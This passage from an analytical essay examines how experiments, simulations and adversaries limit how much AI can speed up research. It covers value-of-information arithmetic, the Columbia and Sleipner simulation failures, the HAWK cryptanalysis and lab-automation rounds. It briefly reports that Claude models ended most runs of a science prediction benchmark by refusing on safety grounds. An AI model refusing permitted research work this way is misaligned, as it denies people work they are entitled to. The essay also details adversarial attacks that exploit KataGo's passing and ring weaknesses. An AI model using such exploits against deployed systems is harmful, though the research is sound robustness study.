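The remedy is to let the model take more steps. If it writes down its reasoning and reads it back, each word or part of a word requires another pass through all the layers, so the number of serial steps grows with the length of the text. Recurrent networks, which take their own output as input, have the same advantage. Liu and colleagues collect experimental results that suggest serial steps help. On mathematics tests, one long chain of reasoning does better than a majority vote among shorter chains with the same total length. At controlling a simulated humanoid, an eight-layer network did better than a four-layer network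 with layers 16 times as wide.

The hypothesis has limits, which the paper acknowledges. It concerns the worst case, so most instances that occur in practice may have shortcuts. A parallel method may also find an approximate answer that is good enough. For problems that take exponential time, the total amount of computing is a bigger obstacle than the need to do it in sequence.

These are large exceptions, and DAD's results suggest that they matter in experimental design. Its single pass did at least as well as long calculations in all three tasks, which would be surprising if good designs usually depended on deep serial reasoning. Step-DAD points the other way, because a minute of further computing improved the later decisions. The question matters little in practice for slow experiments, since a model that needs a thousand passes to choose a recipe may take seconds or minutes, while the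 salt bath takes four days.

### Whether imitation can teach a model to keep learning

Researchers on a long project have to make good decisions after each result and also build on hundreds of results, often with concepts that nobody had when the project began. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and notes that most current AI systems lack it. A language model, for example, normally starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones.

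In March 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a model cannot acquire this ability by imitation. Byrnes imagines a transformer that watches another network learn the video game Breakout from scratch over a million steps. The developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. It may well reproduce the level of play it has seen, but Byrnes predicts that it will not keep improving over another ten million moves and discover strategies its teacher never used. The teacher might have found such strategies if it had kept learning.

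The teacher changed its weights at every step, and each change built on the ones before. The transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of such changes with fixed weights, using only the temporary values it computes while reading its history. Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, because it would consider every possible program, including the teacher's learning algorithm. Real transformers can represent only what fits in a forward pass. There is evidence that they can imitate a few steps of weight changes, which is far fewer than the millions needed here.

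In Byrnes's other thought experiment, a company trains a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then gives the finished model several textbooks on the subject to read. Nobody has run this experiment, but Byrnes expects the model to fail at hard questions that go beyond the books. To understand eigenvectors, for example, a reader first needs to understand matrices, and a model with fixed weights would have to rebuild all the ideas in each pass.

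The main reply is that written reasoning removes the limit on serial steps. A model that has worked out what a matrix is can write an explanation suited to itself. On later passes, its early layers can process that explanation quickly, leaving the later layers free for the next idea. Reinforcement learning could reward models for writing notes that prove useful. Byrnes answers that the notes are just more text, and that the textbooks already contained good explanations. If no text can make eigenvectors clear to an untrained model within one pass, more text will not help. The critic who made this reply concedes that current models are bad at this kind of learning, but still thinks training could produce it.

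Liu and colleagues' theory supports the critic's point that written reasoning lets a fixed network carry out serial computations of any length. But it does not show that training will lead a network to a good learning procedure, which is what Byrnes doubts most. Other critics blame the transformer's design rather than imitation, and think a recurrent network with a large enough memory might do better.

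Byrnes does not accept Algorithm Distillation as a counterexample because he suspects that the students learned their teachers' solutions rather than their way of learning. A cleaner test would use histories that end before the teacher masters the task and check whether the student improves beyond that point. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) offers some support for his suspicion. It studies language models with fixed weights that read raw records of their past attempts and rewards, and concludes that this process is closer to ordinary learning from examples than to reinforcement learning.

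In one of Laskin and colleagues' tests with ten slot machines, the rewards were mostly on odd-numbered machines during training and mostly on even-numbered ones afterwards. The transformer still did nearly as well as the algorithm it had copied, so it must have been using the results of the new trials, not just memorised solutions. But each test lasted only 100 trials, whereas Byrnes's argument is about millions of steps.

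OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem is a more demanding case, and it fits both views. The agents built on shared written insights, as the critics would expect, but OpenAI also switched them to a newly trained version of the model, the kind of weight change that Byrnes considers necessary.

If Byrnes is right, a distilled model with fixed weights could need more rounds than its teacher on a long project because it would stop learning from its experiments, like the model that lost its early results and had to try the slot machines again. Laboratories would then have to retrain it during the project, and those with slow experiments would have plenty of time to do so while they wait. If the critics are right, good notes would be enough. Both retraining and notes depend on experimental results, so the model would still have to wait for each experiment to finish.

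## Replacing experiments with predictions and simulations

A distilled model still has to wait for each experiment it runs, but it may be able to run fewer experiments. If the coating team could predict the result of a salt bath, it could skip the bath and save four days. How accurate the prediction has to be depends on what the team would do with the result.

### When a result is worth having

A formula makes the value of information precise. If y is the result, a is an action and U(a) is what that action turns out to be worth, then

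value of information = E_y[ max_a E(U(a) | y) ] − max_a E(U(a))

Here E is an average weighted by probability, and max_a picks the best available action. In the first term the team chooses after seeing y, and in the second it chooses now. The difference is never negative, because the team can always ignore a result. An experiment is worth running if the difference exceeds its cost plus the value lost to delay.

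Suppose the team is 90% sure that a new coating is sound. Using it earns $100,000 if it is sound and loses $20,000 if it is not, while keeping the old coating earns nothing. A test gives the right verdict 80% of the time, whether the coating is sound or not. Acting now is worth, in thousands of dollars,

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 88

If the coating fails the test, the chance that it is sound drops to 69%, but using it still has an expected gain of about $63,000. The team would therefore use it after either verdict. Adding up the two cases, a pass and a fail, gives

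(0.72 × 100 − 0.02 × 20) + (0.18 × 100 − 0.08 × 20) = 88

The value of information is 88 − 88 = 0. The team would learn something from the test but would make the same decision whatever the result. A batch of three independent tests would be worth about $300, because the team would drop the coating if all three failed.

Suppose a bad coating costs $1,000,000, because a ship has to go back into dry dock. Without a test, switching to the new coating has an expected loss of $10,000, so the team keeps the old one. With a test, the team switches only if the new coating passes, for an expected gain of 0.72 × $100,000 − 0.02 × $1,000,000 = $52,000. The team is still 90% sure and the test is no more accurate than before, but that confidence is no longer enough to skip the experiment, because a bad coating now costs more.

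How much a prediction error matters also depends on the choice being made. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of judgment in AI research, notes that a researcher who can accurately predict an experiment's result can save the computing budget for experiments with uncertain outcomes. The benchmark had language models predict the scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments and divided each error by the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. An error of 1 is therefore as large as the differences the researcher is trying to detect. Some error is unavoidable, because two correct programs for the same experiment can give slightly different scores.

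### How errors build up

A processor that guesses a result soon receives the real one and can correct itself. When a prediction replaces an experiment, no correction arrives, and the next prediction builds on the last. If ten successive predictions are each right with probability 0.95, independently of one another, the chance that all ten are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If predictions are independent and each is correct with probability 0.99, the chance that ten in a row are all correct is 0.90. With an accuracy of 0.8, it is 0.11. At 0.95, a team that wants to be 90% sure of the whole chain can make only two predictions in a row, and a chain of 14 will more likely than not contain an error.

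The same arithmetic shows how often to check against reality. Suppose each predicted step takes a day of work, and a four-day salt bath then shows whether everything since the last check was right. If it wasn't, the team redoes all the steps since that check. With k steps between checks, each attempt takes k + 4 days and succeeds with probability 0.95ᵏ, so the expected number of days per finished step is

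(k + 4) / (k × 0.95ᵏ)

| Steps between checks | Days per step, accuracy 0.95 | Days per step, accuracy 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.26 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 2.72 | 4.56 |
| 7 | 2.25 | 7.49 |
| 10 | 2.34 | 13.04 |
| 20 | 3.35 | 104 |

The best interval between checks is seven steps when predictions are 95% accurate, three when they are 80% accurate and 18 when they are 99% accurate. Slower checks should be less frequent. If each took 30 days, the best interval at 95% accuracy would be 13 steps. Small departures from the best interval slow progress only slightly, but overconfidence slows it considerably. If a team believes its predictions are 95% accurate and checks every seven steps, but the true accuracy is 80%, it will progress more slowly than if it had checked every step.

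Real errors are rarely independent. A simulator might be right about everything for 95% of materials and wrong about everything for the rest. Ten predictions about one material would then all be right with probability 0.95, and a single early check would expose a bad case. One wrong prediction can also cause others by leading the team into conditions where nobody has tested the simulator. Both patterns are reasons to check early. The formula for the value of information also implies that the team should check before any step that would be very hard to undo.

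### How much a strong reasoner can infer

People have long disagreed about how many experiments a very capable AI system could skip. The claim about the falling apple, which titotal disputed, comes from Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, the average human IQ is 140, and the stars begin to flicker in code, one bit per second. After about six weeks, 4,194,304 bits have arrived, which encode a picture. Another picture follows every ten years. Human scientists work out the physics of the senders' universe, and the fifth picture looks almost exactly as they expect. Much later, they gain access to the senders' internet, solve the senders' version of protein folding and trick someone there into mixing vials of proteins that assemble into tiny machines. This last part takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the humans.

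The moral is that people make very poor use of what they observe. Yudkowsky accepts that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. But this limit is generous, since twenty bits could at best single out one of a million equally likely hypotheses, and the first picture contains over four million bits, although many are redundant.

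The story contains more external feedback than its moral suggests. The humans think about two pictures for ten years, yet they still have to make a major revision to their theory when they see the third. They also get the results of the senders' experiments by reading the senders' physics papers. The story's boldest assumption is that the machines at the end, which were designed in simulation, work in the real world with no reported failures.

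In *Thinkism*, an essay published in The Technium the same year, Kevin Kelly attacked a very similar scenario, in which an AI solves protein folding in hours and receives its first proteins by courier two days later. He used "thinkism" to mean the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that nobody could work out how cells age by reading all the existing literature, because much of the necessary data does not exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly also anticipated the reply that simulations could replace experiments. A simulated cell can run fast, he argued, but scientists have to test it against real cells, which are slow. He still expected AI to speed up science significantly.

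Amodei rejects both extremes and asks how much additional intelligence helps with each task. His best example against Kelly is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that scientists had known about since the 1980s. People took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. The published facts were enough to suggest the idea, although researchers still needed experiments to show that it worked. Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent and so fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He is very sceptical of fitting 100 years into one, because researchers have to repeat experiments and hardware designs an "irreducible" number of times to learn what they cannot deduce.

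One critic in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* does not see how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks cannot be sped up or avoided. Blekhman, however, argues in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* (2026) that most biomedical research is held back by things other than reading papers and generating hypotheses. For instance, breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and getting a grant takes 12 to 18 months.

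Much of the dispute concerns how many hypotheses fit the existing data. Yudkowsky's example is fundamental physics, where the laws are short, so a reasoner who prefers short hypotheses can dismiss nearly all others. Even there, a constant downward pull explains three frames of a falling apple and is much simpler than general relativity, so that reasoner would prefer it. Kelly's example is ageing in cells. Evolution assembled cells from a huge number of parts that no short law specifies, which leaves many more hypotheses plausible.

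They also disagree about whether the existing data contain the missing facts. If the facts are not there, Yudkowsky's own condition about correlation supports Kelly. For example, if a particle leaves no trace at the energies that colliders have reached, no analysis of old collisions will reveal its mass. But Kelly asserts that the facts about ageing are missing and does not show it, and useful facts can go unused in the literature for decades, as happened with CRISPR.

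How well predictions can replace experiments probably differs from field to field. One way to find out is to have a system commit to predictions before it sees the results. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) does this with laboratory experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine, using 100 public tasks and 16 private ones. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 ended most of their runs by refusing on safety grounds, so they could not have replaced many of these experiments even if they were able to predict the results.

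### Fewer designs per target

The design of binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target molecule, is some of the clearest evidence that predictions can replace laboratory work. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports that early computational campaigns screened 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find binders, whereas recent methods need tens to hundreds.

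Three antibody design systems illustrate the change: Chai-2 in *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025), the system in Nabla Bio's *JAM-2* (2025), and the one in *Drug-like antibodies with low immunogenicity in human panels designed with Latent-X2* (2025). Shanehsazzadeh, who works at Anthropic, instead had two Claude models design small proteins by running publicly available programs.

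| System | Designs tested per target | Targets with at least one binder |
|---|---|---|
| Chai-2 | up to 20 | half of 52 |
| JAM-2 | 45 in each of two formats | 16 of 16 |
| Latent-X2 | 4 to 24 in each format | 9 of 18 |
| Claude | 30 to 150 | 14 of 15 |

The share of designs that bound their targets was 39% for JAM-2's smaller antibody format, 18% for its full-length antibodies and 27% for Claude's proteins. *Agent-guided de novo design of nanobody binders against a novel cancer target* notes that studies define a hit differently, choose targets of different difficulty and filter their candidates more or less strictly, so these figures can't be used to rank the systems.

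Testing 30 designs instead of 100,000 reduces the number of queries but not necessarily the number of rounds, because a laboratory can screen a large pool of designs together. The laboratory needs fewer rounds if the first batch contains a binder strong enough to use, because it can then skip the rounds that would improve a weak one. For example, JAM-2 produced very tight binders for half of its targets in one round of design, and 42 of Claude's 354 binders were tighter than one nanomolar, meaning that a concentration below a billionth of a mole per litre is enough to occupy half of the binding sites.

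In each campaign, which lasted 24 to 48 hours, Claude chose where on the target to bind, generated candidates and delivered 30 ranked designs per target. It ranked them mainly by the confidence of structure predictors, programs that compute how two molecules fit together. Two outside laboratories then made the designs and measured their binding. The ranking was useful, because 49% of the top-ranked designs bound. Testing only the top five from each campaign would still have found binders for 13 of the 14 successful targets.

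The failures were hard to predict from the scores. None of 90 designs bound to the bacterial protein MBP, and only three of 90 bound to the artificial protein BBF-14. The median scores for these targets were 0.68 to 0.70, hardly lower than the 0.72 for VEGF-A, where 54 of 90 designs worked. If every design had an independent 27% chance of binding, the probability of 90 failures would be less than one in a trillion. The errors must have had a common cause, and one round of measurement exposed it. Shanehsazzadeh concludes that laboratory screening is still the only way to learn which targets have succeeded and how tightly the designs bind.

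Finding a binder is also only an early step in developing a drug. Nobody tested whether Claude's proteins affected their targets, or determined any of the proteins' structures experimentally. For Latent-X2, researchers measured immune reactions to the antibodies in panels of human donors.

Predictors help less when good candidates are rare. *Revisiting Structure-Based Filtering for AI-Designed Antibodies* (2026) resampled 1,935 measured candidates so that about 5% were binders, then kept the top-scoring 20%. Between 11% and 14% of the selected candidates bound, depending on the predictor and the score, compared with 5% of a random selection. In a pool of 100 with five binders, testing the 20 selected candidates would find two or three binders, compared with one for a random 20, and the filter would discard the remaining binders.

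In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*, Cutts, Coller and colleagues (2026) asked whether predictors could have replaced their laboratory rounds. Aptamers are short strands of DNA that fold and bind to a target. In each of three rounds, AI agents designed about 1,000 candidates, and the laboratory work took about ten days. Of the new designs for the protein myoglobin, 10.2% bound in the first round, 3.7% in the second and 33.5% in the third.

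Cutts and colleagues then scored the 1,441 third-round candidates with 12 measures from existing predictors, and calculated how often each measure scored a binder higher than a non-binder. Random guessing would give 0.5. Ten measures got between 0.36 and 0.52. The other two got 0.73 and 0.76, but they only estimate how cleanly a strand folds, without considering the target.

One predictor, Boltz-2, gave high confidence to compact folds that stuck to almost anything, including the magnetic beads used in the test. The agents discovered this from the second-round results and largely abandoned those folds. In the third round, they checked Boltz-2 again by including 25 designs it rated especially highly, and none was a binder. A team that had trusted the predictor and skipped the second round would have kept designing sticky strands.

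### Where a simulator's knowledge comes from

Cutts and colleagues attribute the poor predictions for aptamers to a shortage of data. Researchers have determined few structures of aptamers attached to their targets, and records of strands that failed to bind are scarce. Protein predictors such as AlphaFold were trained on structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. Other simulators use equations instead of stored examples, but those equations also come from rounds of experiments done before the project began.

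Shanehsazzadeh's campaigns relied on such earlier work at several points. The ranking score came from a comparison of predictors on 3,532 designs that laboratories had already tested for binding. Claude's reading list included results from earlier design competitions on four of the targets. Reusing old rounds still saves work, since thousands of projects can draw on the same measurements, and a simulator also lets a team try many options at once. But the savings are largest for targets that resemble those already measured.

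More reasoning does not easily make up for missing experiments. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models predict which changes to an AI system would work best. Giving a model knowledge from earlier real experiments raised the rank correlation between its predictions and the results by 0.27, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. This could help more than switching to another model or letting the model reason for longer. This is a small piece of evidence for Kelly's side, because the models evidently could not work out those facts without being given them.

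Earlier experiments can also mislead a predictor. Cutts and colleagues describe a classifier trained on early aptamer results that had not yet been corrected for strands that stuck to the beads. It learned to favour these strands, and its predictions for later batches were reversed.

A simulation can give wrong results even when the underlying theory is sound. The first Sleipner A oil platform sank in August 1991, at a loss of about $700 million. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, traced the sinking to a computer model that approximated well-established physics too crudely and so underestimated the stress in part of the concrete structure by 47%.

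A different error, using a model far outside the range of the experiments behind it, contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after lift-off, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage to its heat-resistant tiles with a model called Crater. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced Crater to a 1966 equation for impacts by tiny meteoroids. Engineers had later adapted the equation and compared it with results from tests that used pieces of at most three cubic inches. The piece that hit Columbia was about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as large.

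Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this, partly because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces and they assumed it would do the same for a large one. For the wing's leading edge, made of reinforced carbon, they used a similar model, which other engineers had checked against ice in 1984. It predicted that impacts at more than 15 degrees would break through, and on one possible path the foam would have hit the leading edge at 21 degrees. The engineers reasoned that foam is less dense than ice and judged that the panel would hold.

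Photographs could have settled the matter. Spaceflight Now reported that NASA staff made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, but NASA never obtained any. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, told a meeting that the strike did not matter for the current mission because there was little anyone could do about it. By that reasoning, a photograph had no information value, because it could not change what anyone did. But another manager had just told the same meeting that engineers were still going to look at what could be done about any damage, so Ham was treating a photograph as worthless before anyone had worked out which actions were available.

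Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven people on board. In July, investigators fired a 0.76-kilogram piece of foam at a real leading-edge panel. The foam punched a hole about 40 centimetres across, which surprised the testers, according to Warwick. Before the accident, nobody had tested Crater with pieces nearly that large, because engineers did not believe such debris could hit the shuttle.

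## Opponents whose moves cannot be computed in advance

An opponent may change course as soon as someone can predict its moves, unlike steel, which rusts the same way whether or not the coating team has learned to predict it. How much a planner has to observe before acting against an opponent depends on what the planner lacks.

A planner that knows all the opponent's options can calculate the worst the opponent could do and prepare for it. A chess player, for example, can do much of this thinking before the game.

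Calculation will not reveal an opponent's private information, such as the cards in its hand, or its unrecorded habits. The planner has to observe the opponent or plan without this knowledge.

An opponent may also find a weakness that the defender could have found by calculation but didn't. The defender didn't, in principle, have to wait for an attack to discover it, but defenders often learn of such weaknesses only when someone attacks.

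### The worst case and the habit

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores 0. A player who picks each move with probability one third wins, loses and ties equally often, whatever the opponent does. The player therefore averages zero without needing any information about the opponent.

Suppose the opponent plays rock 60% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 20%. Always playing paper then earns, per game,

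0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.4

Always playing rock earns zero on average, and always playing scissors loses 0.4. The rules allow the opponent to have any habit, so the player can find the best choice only by watching the opponent play.

The player loses little by watching here, because they can use the equal mixture in the meantime. In 30 games, this opponent will play rock about 18 times. Someone choosing at random would play rock that often in only about 1 of every 400 sets of 30 games, so the habit is fairly clear by then. The watcher will have scored about 12 points fewer than a player who knew the habit from the start. If the habit is fixed, one round of observation is enough, since the opponent could play all 30 games at once against different people.

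Always playing paper is also a habit, and an opponent who notices it can switch to scissors and win every game. The player could hedge by playing paper in a random half of the games and the equal mixture in the rest. On average, this earns 0.2 per game against the original habit and loses at most 0.5 per game if the opponent adapts. If the opponent keeps adapting, old observations go out of date, so the player has to keep watching.

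A policy's *exploitability* is the most that an ideal opponent could gain from its flaws. It is 0 for the equal mixture, 0.4 for the player who favours rock and 1 for the player who always chooses paper. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that nobody can compute exploitability exactly for a game as large as Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. A successful attack gives only a lower bound.

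A player can prepare for the worst case even when opponents hold private information. A poker player cannot calculate an opponent's cards, but can calculate in advance how often to bet, call and bluff with each hand so that no opponent gains much. Programs that use counterfactual regret minimisation, a method for approaching such a strategy, have beaten professional poker players. To exploit a particular opponent who bluffs too often, a program would still have to see that opponent play.

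### Chess without search

Most strong chess programs search through possible moves and replies before every move they play. Because the rules are known, a developer can do much of this work before the game. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this work a network could learn.

Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program at the time, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. At 50 milliseconds per move, the 15.3 billion estimates took about 8,864 days of computing. No estimate depended on another, so many computers could share the work. They then trained transformers to predict the estimates. During a game, the network rates each legal move and plays the highest-rated one, without looking ahead.

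The network cannot be playing memorised replies, because almost every new game soon reaches positions absent from the training data. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move. In fast games against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level.

The network's rating against other programs was only 2,299, compared with 2,713 for Stockfish. A player rated that far below an opponent can expect to score about 8% of the points. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the ratings of people and programs may not be comparable, that people resign lost games that programs would play on, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

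Among smaller test networks with equal numbers of parameters, those with eight or more layers solved about 80% of the puzzles, while those with two or four layers solved 55% or fewer. This suggests that the number of serial steps matters, although going from 16 layers to 32 brought no further gain. The full-size network tended to switch between winning plans without finishing any, so when its five best moves all appeared to be winning, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish confirm this and choose the move. The system therefore did not play entirely without search.

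*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, describes later networks built to play well rather than to copy Stockfish. They are stronger than Ruoss and colleagues' networks of similar size and need less computation. In one test position, such a network chose the only move that avoids a loss and correctly evaluated the position as a draw.

Distillation thus moved most of the computation to before the game, but the finished network is a fixed policy trained on positions from ordinary games. Ruoss and colleagues could not rule out that opponents who played it many times would find weaknesses. In Go, researchers looked for such weaknesses.

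### Attack and defence in Go

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. It was trained by self-play for more than 15,000 GPU-days and plays far better than any human. Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. This program could query a copy of KataGo for its response to any position, but had no access to the network's internals.

The first attack exploited how Go games end and are scored. Play ends after two passes in a row, and under the scoring rules for computer Go, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones. The attacker scattered stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed as if it had already won. Wang and colleagues then prohibited KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the same attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

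They repeated the training against the repaired program. The new attacker led KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked the improved versions and tested two defences of their own. In one, they alternated nine times between training a defender and training an attacker. In the other, they built a Go program on a transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of network. The table lists attacks from both papers. A "visit" is one step of KataGo's search, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits per move.

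| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the defender | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Early pass | No search | 99.9% |
| Ban on early passing | Ring | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2023 version | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| More practice, December 2023 version | Ring attack, retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
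| Practice on positions from the last two attacks, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Next attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences usually worked against attacks their developers had already seen. For example, after training on ring positions, KataGo won all 50 test games against the original ring attack at only 32 visits per move. But the defences failed against attackers trained afterwards, which mostly used new versions of the ring. The separately trained attack in the table needed less than 5% of the computing that went into the defender.

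The defences still had some effect, as that same attack won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues consider it plausible that much more training of this kind would make attacking KataGo take too much computation to be practical. More search during the game also helps, but the undefended KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games to the ring attack when it used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

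Amateurs beat the attackers, even though the attackers beat KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. A program's strength against ordinary opponents is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against an opponent, human or program, that has studied it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned the ring attack from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer.

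In principle, KataGo's developer could have found the weakness without external information, because the rules of Go and KataGo's network determine how KataGo will respond to a ring, and the developer had both. Anyone with enough computing power could have trained the attacker before KataGo's release. Yet people had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. The developer learned of it from an attack, much as one learns a fact about the outside world.

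A developer who plays both attacker and defender doesn't have to wait for outsiders, but the rounds must still happen in order. The attacker has to train against the finished defender, and the next defender needs examples of the new attack. The external rounds become serial steps of computation, which can be slow. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders.

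Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for more efficient ways to generate attacks, so that a defender could practise against many more of them before release. They also suggest defences that keep updating the program while attackers are probing it. A fixed network will meet attacks that nobody foresaw, and these updates would let the program learn from them.

### The HAWK signature scheme

Engineers face a similar question when they publish a security system and invite others to break it. HAWK is a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. Digital signatures let a recipient check who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK disguises a lattice, which is a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions. Anyone who can undo the disguise can recover the secret key and forge signatures.

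The designers entered HAWK in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute, where outside experts try to break the candidates. NIST announced on 14 May 2026, in *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, that HAWK was still a candidate. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), it had by then survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

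Anthropic published an attack on 28 July. One of its researchers, who was not an expert on lattices, had worked with the model Claude Mythos Preview for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model read the literature, ran computational experiments and exchanged messages. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work.

The idea was to use a hidden symmetry of HAWK's lattice, which reduces the search for the key to a smaller problem. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, estimate the cost of recovering a key in elementary computing steps:

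| Version | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

Breaking either version would still take far too much computation, but the attack recovered a key for the small test version, HAWK-256, in a few hours on one server. Anthropic describes the result as halving HAWK's key strength, though the exponents in the table fall by only 28% and 37%. Doubling the key size would restore the security but make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction.

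The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition on 29 July, at least four weeks after Anthropic showed them the attack in June.

Finding HAWK's weakness took only more computation, with no measurement of the outside world, because the symmetry it depends on follows from the scheme's published definition. Van Gent and Pulles had already proved in *HAWK* (May 2025) that anyone who knew such a symmetry could halve the number of security bits, but they did not find one. Van Gent says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that, looking back, only one modest step was missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, counts three or four earlier attacks that came very close. A person also reached similar results later that week, although Leiden University does not mention whether that person had seen Anthropic's attack.

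Other cryptographers agree that the parts of the attack were already available. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, writes that the HAWK team knew most of the ingredients well. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) describes the attack as an extension of familiar tools that needs no fundamentally new mathematics.

The review of HAWK nevertheless proceeded in rounds, as the Go experiments did. In 2024, researchers found a different symmetry that broke one of HAWK's original security assumptions. The team changed the assumption, van Gent and Pulles studied the new version, and the 2026 attack used their method for its last step. In June 2026, four cryptographers proposed a much faster attack that relied on several unproven assumptions. Saarinen spent two days trying to implement it with the help of AI models, found that one assumption appeared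 to be false, and published this ten days after the proposal. Each step depended on someone having an idea or checking one, so faster thinking could have shortened the whole two years.

Checking an attack can take longer than finding it. A program that recovers keys is easy to test, because anyone can try it on a new key. Claude's other result that month, a faster attack on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES, takes too much computation to test by running it. Claude found the attack in a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

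Publishing HAWK was still a sensible way for its designers to learn about it, because they could not do all the analysis themselves. They relied on outsiders and waited for the results. Designers can now do much of the search for attacks before they submit a scheme, but a search that finds nothing will not prove the scheme safe. Standards already in use are getting the same scrutiny. In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reported a theoretical attack on the kind of lattice behind two of them, though the standards themselves remain secure.

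Whether a scheme has a weakness is a mathematical question, but its designers cannot observe whether an enemy has already found one and kept it secret. They can assume the worst and choose larger keys than the best public attack requires. HAWK's designers knowingly kept that margin small for efficiency, and Ducas now thinks they made it too small.

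## How many rounds recorded research projects have used

The review of HAWK went through several rounds of attack and repair, but faster thinking could have shortened all of them. Records of other projects also don't show how many rounds were necessary. A team that reached its goal in six rounds might have needed only three. A record therefore gives an upper bound on a task's external depth, while the proofs about pointer chasing and combination locks give a lower bound.

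Testing whether a project needed as many rounds as it used means repeating it with the same number of queries in fewer rounds and measuring how much worse the result is. Laboratories have little reason to do this, since they would have to pay for the whole project again. Only two of the cases below come close to such a comparison, and both were done entirely on computers.

### Six rounds of protein synthesis

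Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. A chemist breaks cells open and mixes their contents, called lysate, with DNA that encodes the protein, along with salts, sugars, amino acids and other chemicals. The ingredients affect one another, so the best recipe is hard to work out by reasoning alone.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-5 searched for cheaper recipes for making a fluorescent test protein, using a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 designed plates of 78 recipes each. The robots prepared each recipe four times, usually left the plates for 20 hours, and measured how much protein each reaction had made. GPT-5 then received the results and designed the next batch of plates.

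| Round | Plates | Recipes | New before this round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | Nothing (GPT-5 relied on its training) | Starting point |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results of round 1 | Lower cost, similar yield |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra reagents that GPT-5 had suggested | Lower cost, higher yield |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Better DNA and lysate, internet and computer access, raw data, a key paper | Large improvement in both |
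| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Results of round 4 | Further improvement in both |
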